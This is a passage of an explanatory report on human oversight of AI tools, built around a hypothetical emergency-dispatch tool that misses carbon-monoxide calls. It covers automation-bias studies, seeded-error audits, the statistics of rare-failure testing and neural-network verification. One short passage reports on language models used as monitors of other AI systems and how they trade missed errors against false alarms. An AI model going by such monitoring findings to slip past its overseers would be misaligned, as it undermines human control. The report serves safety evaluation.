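|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the radiologists never read images without suggestions, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the ratings, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. A high error rate ought to make readers more suspicious, so the experiment may understate the problem in this respect.

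Sánchez describes another experiment that is closer to the dispatch tool's failure, which is a missing alarm. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and used a set of images with unusually many errors.

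Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect people from bad AI advice. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw the AI's predictions with image-based explanations, and 231 saw the predictions alone.

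A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from the wrong advice, as summarised in *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026). The explanations did make some of the errors visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. So people may not reject a model's output even when an explanation accurately shows that the model relied on irrelevant features.

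Explanations can also add little when the advice is mostly good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image regions behind the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

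Training doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

### Advice with citations

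*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied a more persuasive kind of advice. The system, CORA, uses a language model that retrieves medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answer. In the experiment, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, for 736 decisions in total. They first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

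On average, the system improved accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

The 48 decisions in which the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong matter most for oversight. Physicians kept their initial answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when at least one source seemed to.

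Neither rate is precise because the numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 79% to 100% and from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign the support at random. The physicians judged it themselves, and someone already half persuaded by an answer may be quicker to see support for it, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

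Citations made physicians more willing to follow CORA's advice, whether it was good or bad, so removing them would not clearly be an improvement. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 93 of 121 decisions (77%) if a source seemed to support it, and in 17 of 50 (34%) if none did.

The dispatch tool has no citations, but its highlighted words might work similarly. When the tool misses a carbon monoxide call, even faithful highlights could persuade the call-taker that its mark is right.

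### Experts doing their own work

Evidence also suggests that automation bias is weaker in real work than in many experiments. Ziadeh and Knoche's survey of studies on explainable AI found nine that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found bias recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used domain experts on tasks unlike their jobs. In three, experts did tasks similar to their real work, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

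Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to check the advice properly. Their breakdown adds up to ten studies instead of nine, so the count is approximate, but the pattern is plausible. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, and they don't have to live with the consequences of a mistake as a call-taker who ignores a dying caller does.

Still, motivation can't be the whole explanation. Dratsch, Jabbour and Chanda all tested medical professionals on questions from their own fields, and wrong advice misled many of them. Those participants had no real patient waiting, so they might behave differently at work.

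The best field figures on human oversight, reported by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, come from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. In 67 of those 115 visits, the recommendation reached the final medical record, so clinicians kept it out about 42% of the time. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure whether or not clinicians had the system. Experts at work evidently catch many errors but also miss many, and the missed errors don't always harm the patient.

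### What this could mean for the rare calls

Suppose the dispatch tool misses 10 of the year's 20 carbon monoxide calls, and call-takers working without it would recognise 8 of those 10. Eight is a generous assumption, because the symptoms that cause the tool to miss these calls can also mislead a person. To measure whether oversight catches the tool's errors, we need to know how many of those 8 the call-takers still recognise when the screen shows "not urgent".

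At the 92% rate from Chanda and colleagues' experiment, call-takers would keep about 7 of the 8. At the 34.8% rate, they would keep about 3. In the mammography study of missed cancers, sensitivity with the AI was 55% of what it was without, and at that rate they would keep 4 or 5. These figures are only illustrative, because the rates come from dermatologists answering exam questions and radiologists looking at images, whereas call-takers have seconds to decide. The centre would have to measure its own rate.

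In this calculation, if call-takers also follow the tool on the 10 calls it marks correctly, ambulances go at once to about 17 of the 20 callers at the higher rate and about 13 at the lower. If call-takers would recognise 80% of carbon monoxide calls without the tool, they would send ambulances at once to 16 of the 20. So if they keep fewer than three quarters of their correct judgements when the tool disagrees, the centre would do better on carbon monoxide without the tool, even if it improves results on every other kind of emergency.

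### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. He surveyed 41 policy documents, of which 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. He finds that the vast majority of research contradicts the policies' shared assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but typically to detain people the algorithm would release.

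Green also argues that the rules legitimise faulty tools. When critics object that an algorithm makes mistakes, its vendor can reply that a person makes the final decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted risk scores in sentencing on the basis that judges would use their discretion. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who made the final decision. In the dispatch centre, that would be a call-taker who had a few seconds to decide, saw a reassuring mark on the screen and works for a manager who counts unnecessary ambulances.

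Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate, with evidence that the planned oversight works. They would also need public review and approval before using it. If the evidence is insufficient, Green thinks they should not adopt the algorithm. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions.

One reply is that oversight works under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) describes the research as mixed and cites cases where operators did identify a system's errors. Faas and colleagues summarise its conditions for effective oversight as the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own conduct and the right intentions. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

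Sánchez reports a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. This is good evidence for adopting that system, but it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, because no group of women had their images read by the AI alone.

Defenders of the AI Act can add that Article 14 is one requirement among several. It directs oversight particularly at risks that remain despite the others, so a provider can't legally rely on a call-taker to make up for an inaccurate tool. But the Act sets no numerical level of accuracy, so a provider could argue that a lower level is "appropriate" because a person checks every call, and Green's worry would still apply.

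Green's strongest conclusion, that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms, now seems too broad. But he seems right to demand evidence before adoption, and none of these replies removes the need for it. If oversight works only under certain conditions, a deployer has to show that its own call-takers work under them. Green's demand is a higher standard than Article 14 sets on its face.

### Auditing oversight with seeded errors

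The most direct evidence comes from planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch. Ordinary records are rarely enough, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, because a single bad decision can't establish automation bias. The person might have made the same mistake without the AI, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. They consider expert review of records more practical, for example checking time stamps for signs of inattention. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement empirically could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that regulators will require such an expensive measure everywhere.

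For the dispatch centre, clinicians would write scripts based on past calls and agree on the right response to each before the test. Actors would record the scripts. The auditors would then play the recordings to call-takers, whose normal screens would show marks that the auditors control. A training room is the safest place for this, but people pay more attention when they know they are being tested. Seeding errors into live work avoids that problem, but someone would have to stop the ambulance before it leaves, and no fake call could occupy a line that a real caller needs.

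The audit should include calls that sound alarming but are correctly marked as not urgent. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. Two invented shifts show why:

| | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks overridden | 33 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Right marks overridden | 6 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | 1.37 | 1.07 |
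| Threshold (c) | 0.56 | −0.29 |

Call-takers on the night shift are worse at telling right marks from wrong ones, but they catch more errors because they override more marks of both kinds. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many ambulances the service has.

The values of d′ and c include a correction for small counts, which adds one half to the number of overrides and one to the number of calls. A call-taker who caught five errors out of five would otherwise have a hit rate of 100% and an infinite d′. The correction lowers the hit rate to 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. Five calls are far too few to judge an individual, so the centre should pool results across call-takers or over several audits.

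*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same two measures to language models that oversee other AI systems. When these overseers received more detailed records of how a recommendation came about, they became more willing to reject it, and so rejected more correct work. The results don't apply directly to people, but they are a reason to measure false alarms when an overseer receives more information.

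To test whether call-takers miss an emergency because they defer to the tool or because they don't know the signs, different call-takers should hear the same recording with a wrong mark, a right mark or no mark. Suppose they recognise 80% of a set of carbon monoxide recordings with no mark and 40% with a wrong one. The wrong mark has then halved their correct judgements, and the centre can use its own figure in place of the physicians' rates. If they recognise only 40% in both conditions, the wrong mark isn't causing the errors, and they need medical training or better questions to ask. Results for carbon monoxide calls should be reported separately, and the auditors shouldn't announce that the test includes these calls.

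People catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the proportion of seeded errors affects the result. In normal work, one "not urgent" mark in 856 is wrong. If auditors add 60 wrong marks to 12,000 live calls marked as not urgent, about 26 days' work, the rate rises to about one in 160. By the earlier calculation, call-takers who adjusted fully to this rate would catch 76% of the errors during the audit, compared with 50% normally. Real call-takers probably adjust less, but the audit would still make oversight look better than it is. A training session in which a third of the marks are wrong would exaggerate how well oversight works much more.

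Between audits, the centre can track indicators that take less work to measure. Sebin and Karaman Sebin list the rate of agreement with wrong advice, the override rate and the time spent verifying advice. Sánchez also proposes testing people without the AI, and notes that these indicators still need validation. The override rate is ambiguous without seeded errors, because it can fall when the tool improves or when call-takers stop checking.

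If an audit shows that call-takers abandon good judgements because of wrong marks, the centre can change when the mark appears. Ziadeh and Knoche cite evidence that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view, and that forming a view first can lead to better use of the advice and more accurate decisions. The screen could therefore hold back the mark until the call-taker has entered a provisional decision. This would delay urgent marks by a few seconds. Showing urgent marks immediately and holding back only the others would avoid this delay, but call-takers would soon learn that a missing mark means the tool has not rated the call as urgent. The centre could try both arrangements on the same recordings and compare the hits, the false alarms and the delay.

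## Testing for rare failures before release

Before release, a provider can play recordings of real calls through the dispatch tool and count how many urgent ones it misses. With 10,000 urgent calls a year, this soon gives a precise estimate of overall sensitivity. But only 20 of the year's calls involve carbon monoxide, and even if the tool caught all of them, that would be weak evidence that it catches such calls reliably.

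### How many cases a test needs

If the tool misses a share p of carbon monoxide calls and the calls are independent, the chance that it gets n in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool that misses 10% would get 20 out of 20 right about 12% of the time, so a year without a miss could easily be luck.

Statisticians usually rule out only those miss rates that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible, called the 95% upper bound:

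p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 20 calls without a miss, the bound is 13.9%. A perfect year therefore doesn't establish the 90% sensitivity that the provider claimed for these calls. Solving the formula for n gives the number of calls needed, and a similar calculation covers a test with one miss:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Calls needed with no miss | Calls needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
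| Sensitivity above 90% | 29 (1.5 years) | 46 (2.3 years) |
| Sensitivity above 95% | 59 (3 years) | 93 (4.7 years) |
| Sensitivity above 99% | 299 (15 years) | 473 (24 years) |

The simple pass mark of 18 out of 20 is unreliable. A tool with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass 21% of the time, and one with exactly 90% would fail 32% of the time.

These numbers also depend on the cases being independent and the tool staying the same throughout the test, and both conditions are easy to break. If ten people in one block of flats call about the same leak, their calls are closer to one case than to ten. A provider can replay saved recordings through each new version of the tool, so an update needn't restart the count. But once developers have used a recording to correct the tool, success on that recording is no longer independent evidence, so the provider has to withhold some recordings from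 them.

### The classic results

Engineers working on software for aircraft and nuclear plants ran into this limit long before modern machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

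Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to test the hope that engineers could fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

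*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by a more general route. If a system has run for some time without failing, and nobody had any earlier reason to think it reliable or unreliable, there is an even chance that it will fail within the same length of time again. So a tool that has handled 20 carbon monoxide calls without a miss has roughly even odds of getting through the next 20. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

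The best-known application is to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Robotaxis have since driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, but mostly after release.

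Measuring a failure rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 failures, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the fatality rate for human driving. If the dispatch tool misses one carbon monoxide call in twenty, estimating that rate to the same precision would take more than 90 years.

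Calls reach the dispatch tool slowly enough that it can be tested much faster than it is used, an advantage over a flight computer, which processes ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli showed that even the one-in-a-billion target needs only 1.3 years of testing if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. A carbon monoxide call arrives about every 18 days, and a computer can process a recording in seconds, but there are too few real calls and too few correct answers to compare the tool's marks with. Butler and Finelli also point out that judging whether an output is right often takes longer than producing it.

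### Counting evidence from before the test

A provider usually knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian inference expresses that knowledge as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. But when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use a version called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor might say only, "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%." Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim. Zhao and colleagues proved that this worst prior puts all its probability on just two possible miss rates. For n calls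 without a miss, the resulting confidence that the true miss rate is no higher than p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the prior confidence (here 90%) and ε is the miss rate it refers to (here 1%). The formula treats a good tool as only just meeting the 1% goal, and a bad tool as only just exceeding p, where it is hardest to detect.

To reach 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, the provider would then need 19 calls without a miss instead of 59. Those 19 calls are less than a year's supply. With a prior confidence of 50% it would need 72 calls, and with 10% it would need 125. Prior evidence reduces the testing needed here only if it justifies a prior confidence above about 63%.

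Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. With 90% prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death would be enough to show that they were at least as safe. With 10% prior confidence, it would take 476 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. RAND used a different standard of proof, however. Its 95% means that a car no safer than the benchmark would rarely pass the test, whereas the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, given the prior.

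A single failure can remove the benefit entirely. Suppose the assessor also believes that no tool could miss fewer than one call in a thousand, because telephone lines sometimes fail. After one miss, the provider would need 94 calls in total, compared with 93 in the standard calculation. The worst prior is now one in which a good tool is nearly perfect, and such a tool would hardly ever have produced that miss. No amount of successful testing can establish a miss rate below the original 1% goal, because the prior includes no grounds for expecting a lower rate.

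Justifying the 90% is the hard part. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulations, or a simple safety mechanism that doesn't use machine learning and can be verified by conventional methods. In the dispatch tool, that mechanism might be the rule that treats a headache as urgent when a second person in the home is ill. Engineers can verify that the rule works as written, but the provider also needs evidence that callers mention the second person.

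A good record with earlier products gives only limited support for a new one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company with eight successful products would reach 90%, but only if the ninth is similar to the others and somebody has established that the first eight succeeded on comparably rare cases. Zhao and colleagues say that finding priors strong enough for the safety levels wanted in autonomous vehicles is still an unsolved problem. Their method is more useful for moderate claims like the 5% one.

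### Equal test scores, different failures

These calculations apply to one trained model. If the provider retrains it on the same data, the new model may perform as well overall but behave differently on rare calls.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the choice of seed mattered far more. A model's accuracy on ordinary images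 was of little use in predicting its accuracy on the altered ones.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so any model that made full use of the data would have learned to rely on them. With underspecification, the training data don't determine whether a model learns a shortcut, so one training run may produce a model that relies on it and another may not.

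There were signs of this in medical systems too. Ten otherwise identical models for detecting eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Ten models for skin conditions varied more within some skin types than they did overall. For most skin types the variation could have been chance, but for one type, with 798 images, it seemed more systematic.

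Later work has examined individual patients. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image. In their main experiments, the 50 models in each group differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. All but two of the models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet the share of images whose diagnosis depended on those starting values ranged from 1.2% for one blood-cell classifier to 50% for one breast-ultrasound classifier.

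Language models show related effects. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds agree faster and more reliably on frequent words than on infrequent ones. According to Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, performance on some tasks falls into two clusters across seeds, so one training run may produce an ability that another lacks. Both findings suggest that performance on unusual inputs is particularly at risk when a model is retrained, though neither paper studied emergency calls.

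It is also hard to establish whether two models really differ on a rare group. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care across 158 patient groups. Estimated vulnerability to disagreement between the models was highest among heart patients aged 80 or over, but that group was too small to support a firm conclusion. Only the group of all heart patients had both a statistically distinguishable result and enough data to support it. One model was also clearly less accurate overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate disagreement between equally good models.

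For the dispatch tool, the provider could train ten versions with different seeds and run them all on the same 20 carbon monoxide recordings. If some versions catch 8 and others 18, the training data do not determine how the tool handles these calls, and the provider must repeat the test after every retraining. Releasing the best version and quoting its score would be misleading. If all ten had a true sensitivity of 70% and made independent errors, the best would typically catch about 17 of the 20 recordings by luck.

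The versions can agree and still be wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend using several models and referring a case to an expert when the models disagree. This improved accuracy, but model after model misclassified certain images, and comparing models can't reveal those errors. For example, all ten versions of the dispatch tool might learn that "flu" means "not urgent".

A provider can also estimate accuracy on new data without knowing the right answers, for example from the models' confidence or how much they agree with one another. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail when the groups in the data come from strong spurious correlations, which are associations that hold in most of the data but not for every group. The link between the word "flu" and a harmless illness is probably one of these, so the provider still needs carbon monoxide calls with confirmed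 diagnoses.

### Collecting rare cases deliberately

The simplest way to get more evidence is to look for more real cases. If 30 dispatch centres of the same size pooled their recordings, they would have 600 carbon monoxide calls a year, and collecting 299 would take six months instead of 15 years. They could also trace calls from hospital records of confirmed poisonings. The test set would then contain a far higher share of poisonings than normal traffic does, so the provider would have to measure false alarms separately on ordinary calls.

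Pooling assumes that calls from other centres are similar to the missing local calls, but centres may use different opening questions or recording equipment. Tracing calls from hospital records also over-represents severe cases, because people with mild poisoning may never be diagnosed.

Suppose the tool catches 99% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones. If 80% of the collected cases are severe, the tool will catch about 93% of the collected cases. If only 40% of the poisoned people who call are severe cases, its real sensitivity is about 82%. Collecting more calls in the same way would narrow the margin of error around the 93% figure without correcting it. The provider can reweight the results if it records severity and has an independent estimate of how common mild cases are.

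### Generating calls that nobody made

A provider can also have a language model write hundreds of carbon monoxide calls and turn them into speech. Clinicians can decide the right response to each script in advance, and developers can add any rare details they want. Because real calls are missing, the provider then has to assume that the tool handles a generated call as it would a real one.

Call scripts written by a language model may describe poisoning too neatly. If the model learned from medical leaflets, its simulated callers may list a headache, nausea and a faulty boiler, while a real caller talks mostly about a feverish child. The tool could do well on such scripts and still miss real calls. The problem is worse if the developers also trained the tool on scripts from the same model.

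Generating many test calls can also make results look more precise than they are. Suppose a provider makes 100 variations on each of ten scripts, changing the voice, the street and the background noise. If results for variations of the same script have a correlation of 0.5, the usual formula for clustered data gives an effective sample size of 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 20 independent calls. It would therefore be wrong to apply the 3/n rule with n = 1,000.

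Testers can measure realism by mixing real and generated calls and asking experienced call-takers, or a trained classifier, to tell them apart. A score near 50% means that they can't. But the tool may react to something the listeners don't notice, so testers also need to compare its scores on real and generated calls. With 20 real carbon monoxide calls, that comparison is rough. If the tool catches 18, the standard error of its detection rate is almost seven percentage points, so a substantial difference from the generated calls could go undetected.

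Researchers on self-driving cars have gone furthest in measuring how realistic generated scenarios are. Waymo's public Sim Agents Challenge scores simulated traffic by how likely the simulation is to produce the recorded behaviour of real road users. The leading entries in 2025 scored a little under 0.8 out of 1. Even an excellent simulator would score below 1, because people behave differently in the same situation, so the score is better for ranking simulators than for certifying one. Because the score is an average over many recorded scenes, a simulator could also do well on it while getting rare collisions wrong.

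### Simulating the whole situation

Recorded calls don't include replies to questions that the original call-taker never asked. If the provider adds a prompt such as "Is anyone else at home unwell?", testing it requires a simulated caller who can reply, and perhaps a simulated queue of other calls. Simulation lets the provider test many of these exchanges without endangering anyone.

Simulated testing assumes that the simulator includes everything that matters to the result. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their earlier paper and observed that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Doubt had therefore shifted to whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the means of deciding which outputs are correct. They also explained that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the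 evidence available about it, contrary to the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

A million simulated carbon monoxide calls without a miss would give an upper bound of about three misses per million. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out something that makes the tool fail, such as callers too confused to answer the new question. The provider then can't be much more than 90% confident in that bound. Simulating another million calls won't raise that confidence, though comparing the simulated callers with recordings of real ones might.

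In their templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend listing specific reasons a claim might be unsupported, which they call defeaters, and answering each one. In the dispatch test, one defeater would be that simulated callers never interrupt. The provider could answer it by adding interruptions and checking how often real callers interrupt.

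### Importance sampling

Even a good simulator wastes most of its runs on ordinary situations if it generates situations as often as they occur in real life. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test. The provider then corrects for this by weighting each simulated call by its probability in real life divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose the tool fails mainly when the caller is confused and the line is bad. If 2% of urgent callers are confused and 1% have a bad line, and the two are independent, both occur in 0.02% of urgent calls. A simulation of 10,000 ordinary urgent calls would contain about two such calls.

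The provider instead gives half the simulated callers confusion and half a bad line, so a quarter have both. Each of these calls gets a weight of 0.0002 / 0.25, or 0.0008. In 1,000 simulated calls, about 250 have both conditions. If the tool misses 150 of them and no others, the estimated rate of such misses is

150 × 0.0008 / 1,000 = 0.00012

or 1.2 per 10,000 urgent calls. The standard error is about 7.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 1.5 million simulated calls to be as precise.

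The method makes up for missing failures by using knowledge of how often the conditions behind them occur, so the estimate will be wrong if that knowledge is wrong. Confused callers, for example, may be hard to hear because they hold the phone badly or wander away from it. If this is true of half of them, both conditions occur together in 1% of urgent calls, and the true miss rate is 50 times the estimate. The small standard error doesn't show this mistake, because it reflects only the number of simulated calls. The estimate also leaves out any cause of failure that the provider did not include in the simulation.

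### Searching for failures automatically

Search software looks for failures rather than trying to reproduce normal conditions. It changes a call step by step, keeps the changes that lower the tool's score, and continues until the tool marks an emergency as not urgent. For example, it might start with a carbon monoxide call that the tool catches, then find that the tool misses it when the caller mentions a flu jab and speaks over a television.

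Each realistic failure the search finds is evidence of a fault. But the search doesn't estimate how common the fault is, because it targets conditions where the tool is weak. Littlewood and Strigini similarly described stress testing in 1993 as more useful for finding bugs than for evaluating dependability. After a search, the provider can use importance sampling to estimate how often the conditions it found occur together.

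A search also needs a rule for which changes are allowed. If the rule is too loose, the software finds calls that nobody would ever make, or removes so many symptoms that the call is no longer an emergency. If it is too strict, the software can't find the real failures. Clinicians therefore have to review a sample of the results and what the rule excludes.

When a search finds no failures, the provider is assuming that it would have found one if it existed. Developers can test this by planting known faults in a copy of the tool and counting how many the search finds. They can also estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered by comparing two search methods. If one finds 30 kinds, the other finds 20, and 12 appear in both, there are about 30 × 20 / 12, or 50, kinds in all. Together the methods have found 38, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. This calculation, which ecologists use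 to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two methods find failures independently. For example, if neither method varies what a second person in the house says, both will miss the failures that depend on it, and the estimate of 12 will be too low.

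## Proving behaviour for inputs that were never tested

A search for failures can miss some, but a proof can rule them out for a defined set of inputs, even an infinite one. For example, we can prove that the square of a real number is never negative without testing every number, because the proof uses only properties that all real numbers share. Similarly, formal verification software calculates limits on a neural network's output that hold for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tested.

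### Bounding and splitting

Suppose some homes have a connected carbon monoxide alarm that sends its reading with an emergency call, and the dispatch tool scores the reading with a tiny network. If x is the reading in hundreds of parts per million (ppm), the network computes

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

score = a − b

The function max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The score rises from 0 to 1 as the reading rises from 0 to 100 ppm, then stays at 1. The tool marks a call as urgent if the score is above 0.4.

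The provider first states a property. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. Here the input condition is a reading from 100 to 300 ppm, and the output condition is a score above 0.4.

The verifier then bounds each layer. When x is between 1 and 3, a must be between 1 and 3 and b must be between 0 and 2, so the score can't be lower than 1 − 2 = −1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove anything, because it combines the smallest a, which occurs at 100 ppm, with the largest b, which occurs at 300 ppm.

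The verifier therefore splits the region into two halves, 100 to 200 ppm and 200 to 300 ppm, but the lower bound is 0 on each. When it splits each half again, all four pieces have a lower bound of 0.5. That is above 0.4, so the property holds for all the infinitely many readings in the region.

If the region had started at 30 ppm, no amount of splitting would have produced a proof, because the score at 30 ppm is 0.3. The verifier could return that reading as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the result can also be inconclusive, for instance because the verifier runs out of time.

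Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Above 100 ppm, a equals x and b equals x − 1, so a verifier that keeps these formulas instead of separate ranges can calculate without splitting that the score is exactly 1. Splitting the input region is impractical for networks with many inputs, since halving the range of each of 1,000 inputs gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pieces. Verifiers can split on a ReLU instead, treating the case where it passes on its input separately from the case where it returns zero.

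### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice for inputs that fell between the tested ones.

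In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked these networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Their program searches for an input that violates the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard method for solving linear inequalities, by letting ReLUs temporarily take impossible values and then repairing them. Only after several repairs to a ReLU does it consider the active and inactive cases separately. If it rules out a violation in every case, no input violates the property.

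The program proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. For another property, it found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, confirming a fault that simulations had also revealed. Some checks took days, and some never finished.

One result showed that even experts find it hard to choose the right property. They had specified that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The program found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The proofs also cover only the advice, not whether following it prevents collisions, which was left for later work.

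### Why verification can be slow

A network with 300 ReLUs, each of which either passes on its input or returns zero, has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to consider. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed violation is therefore easy to check, but finding one is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

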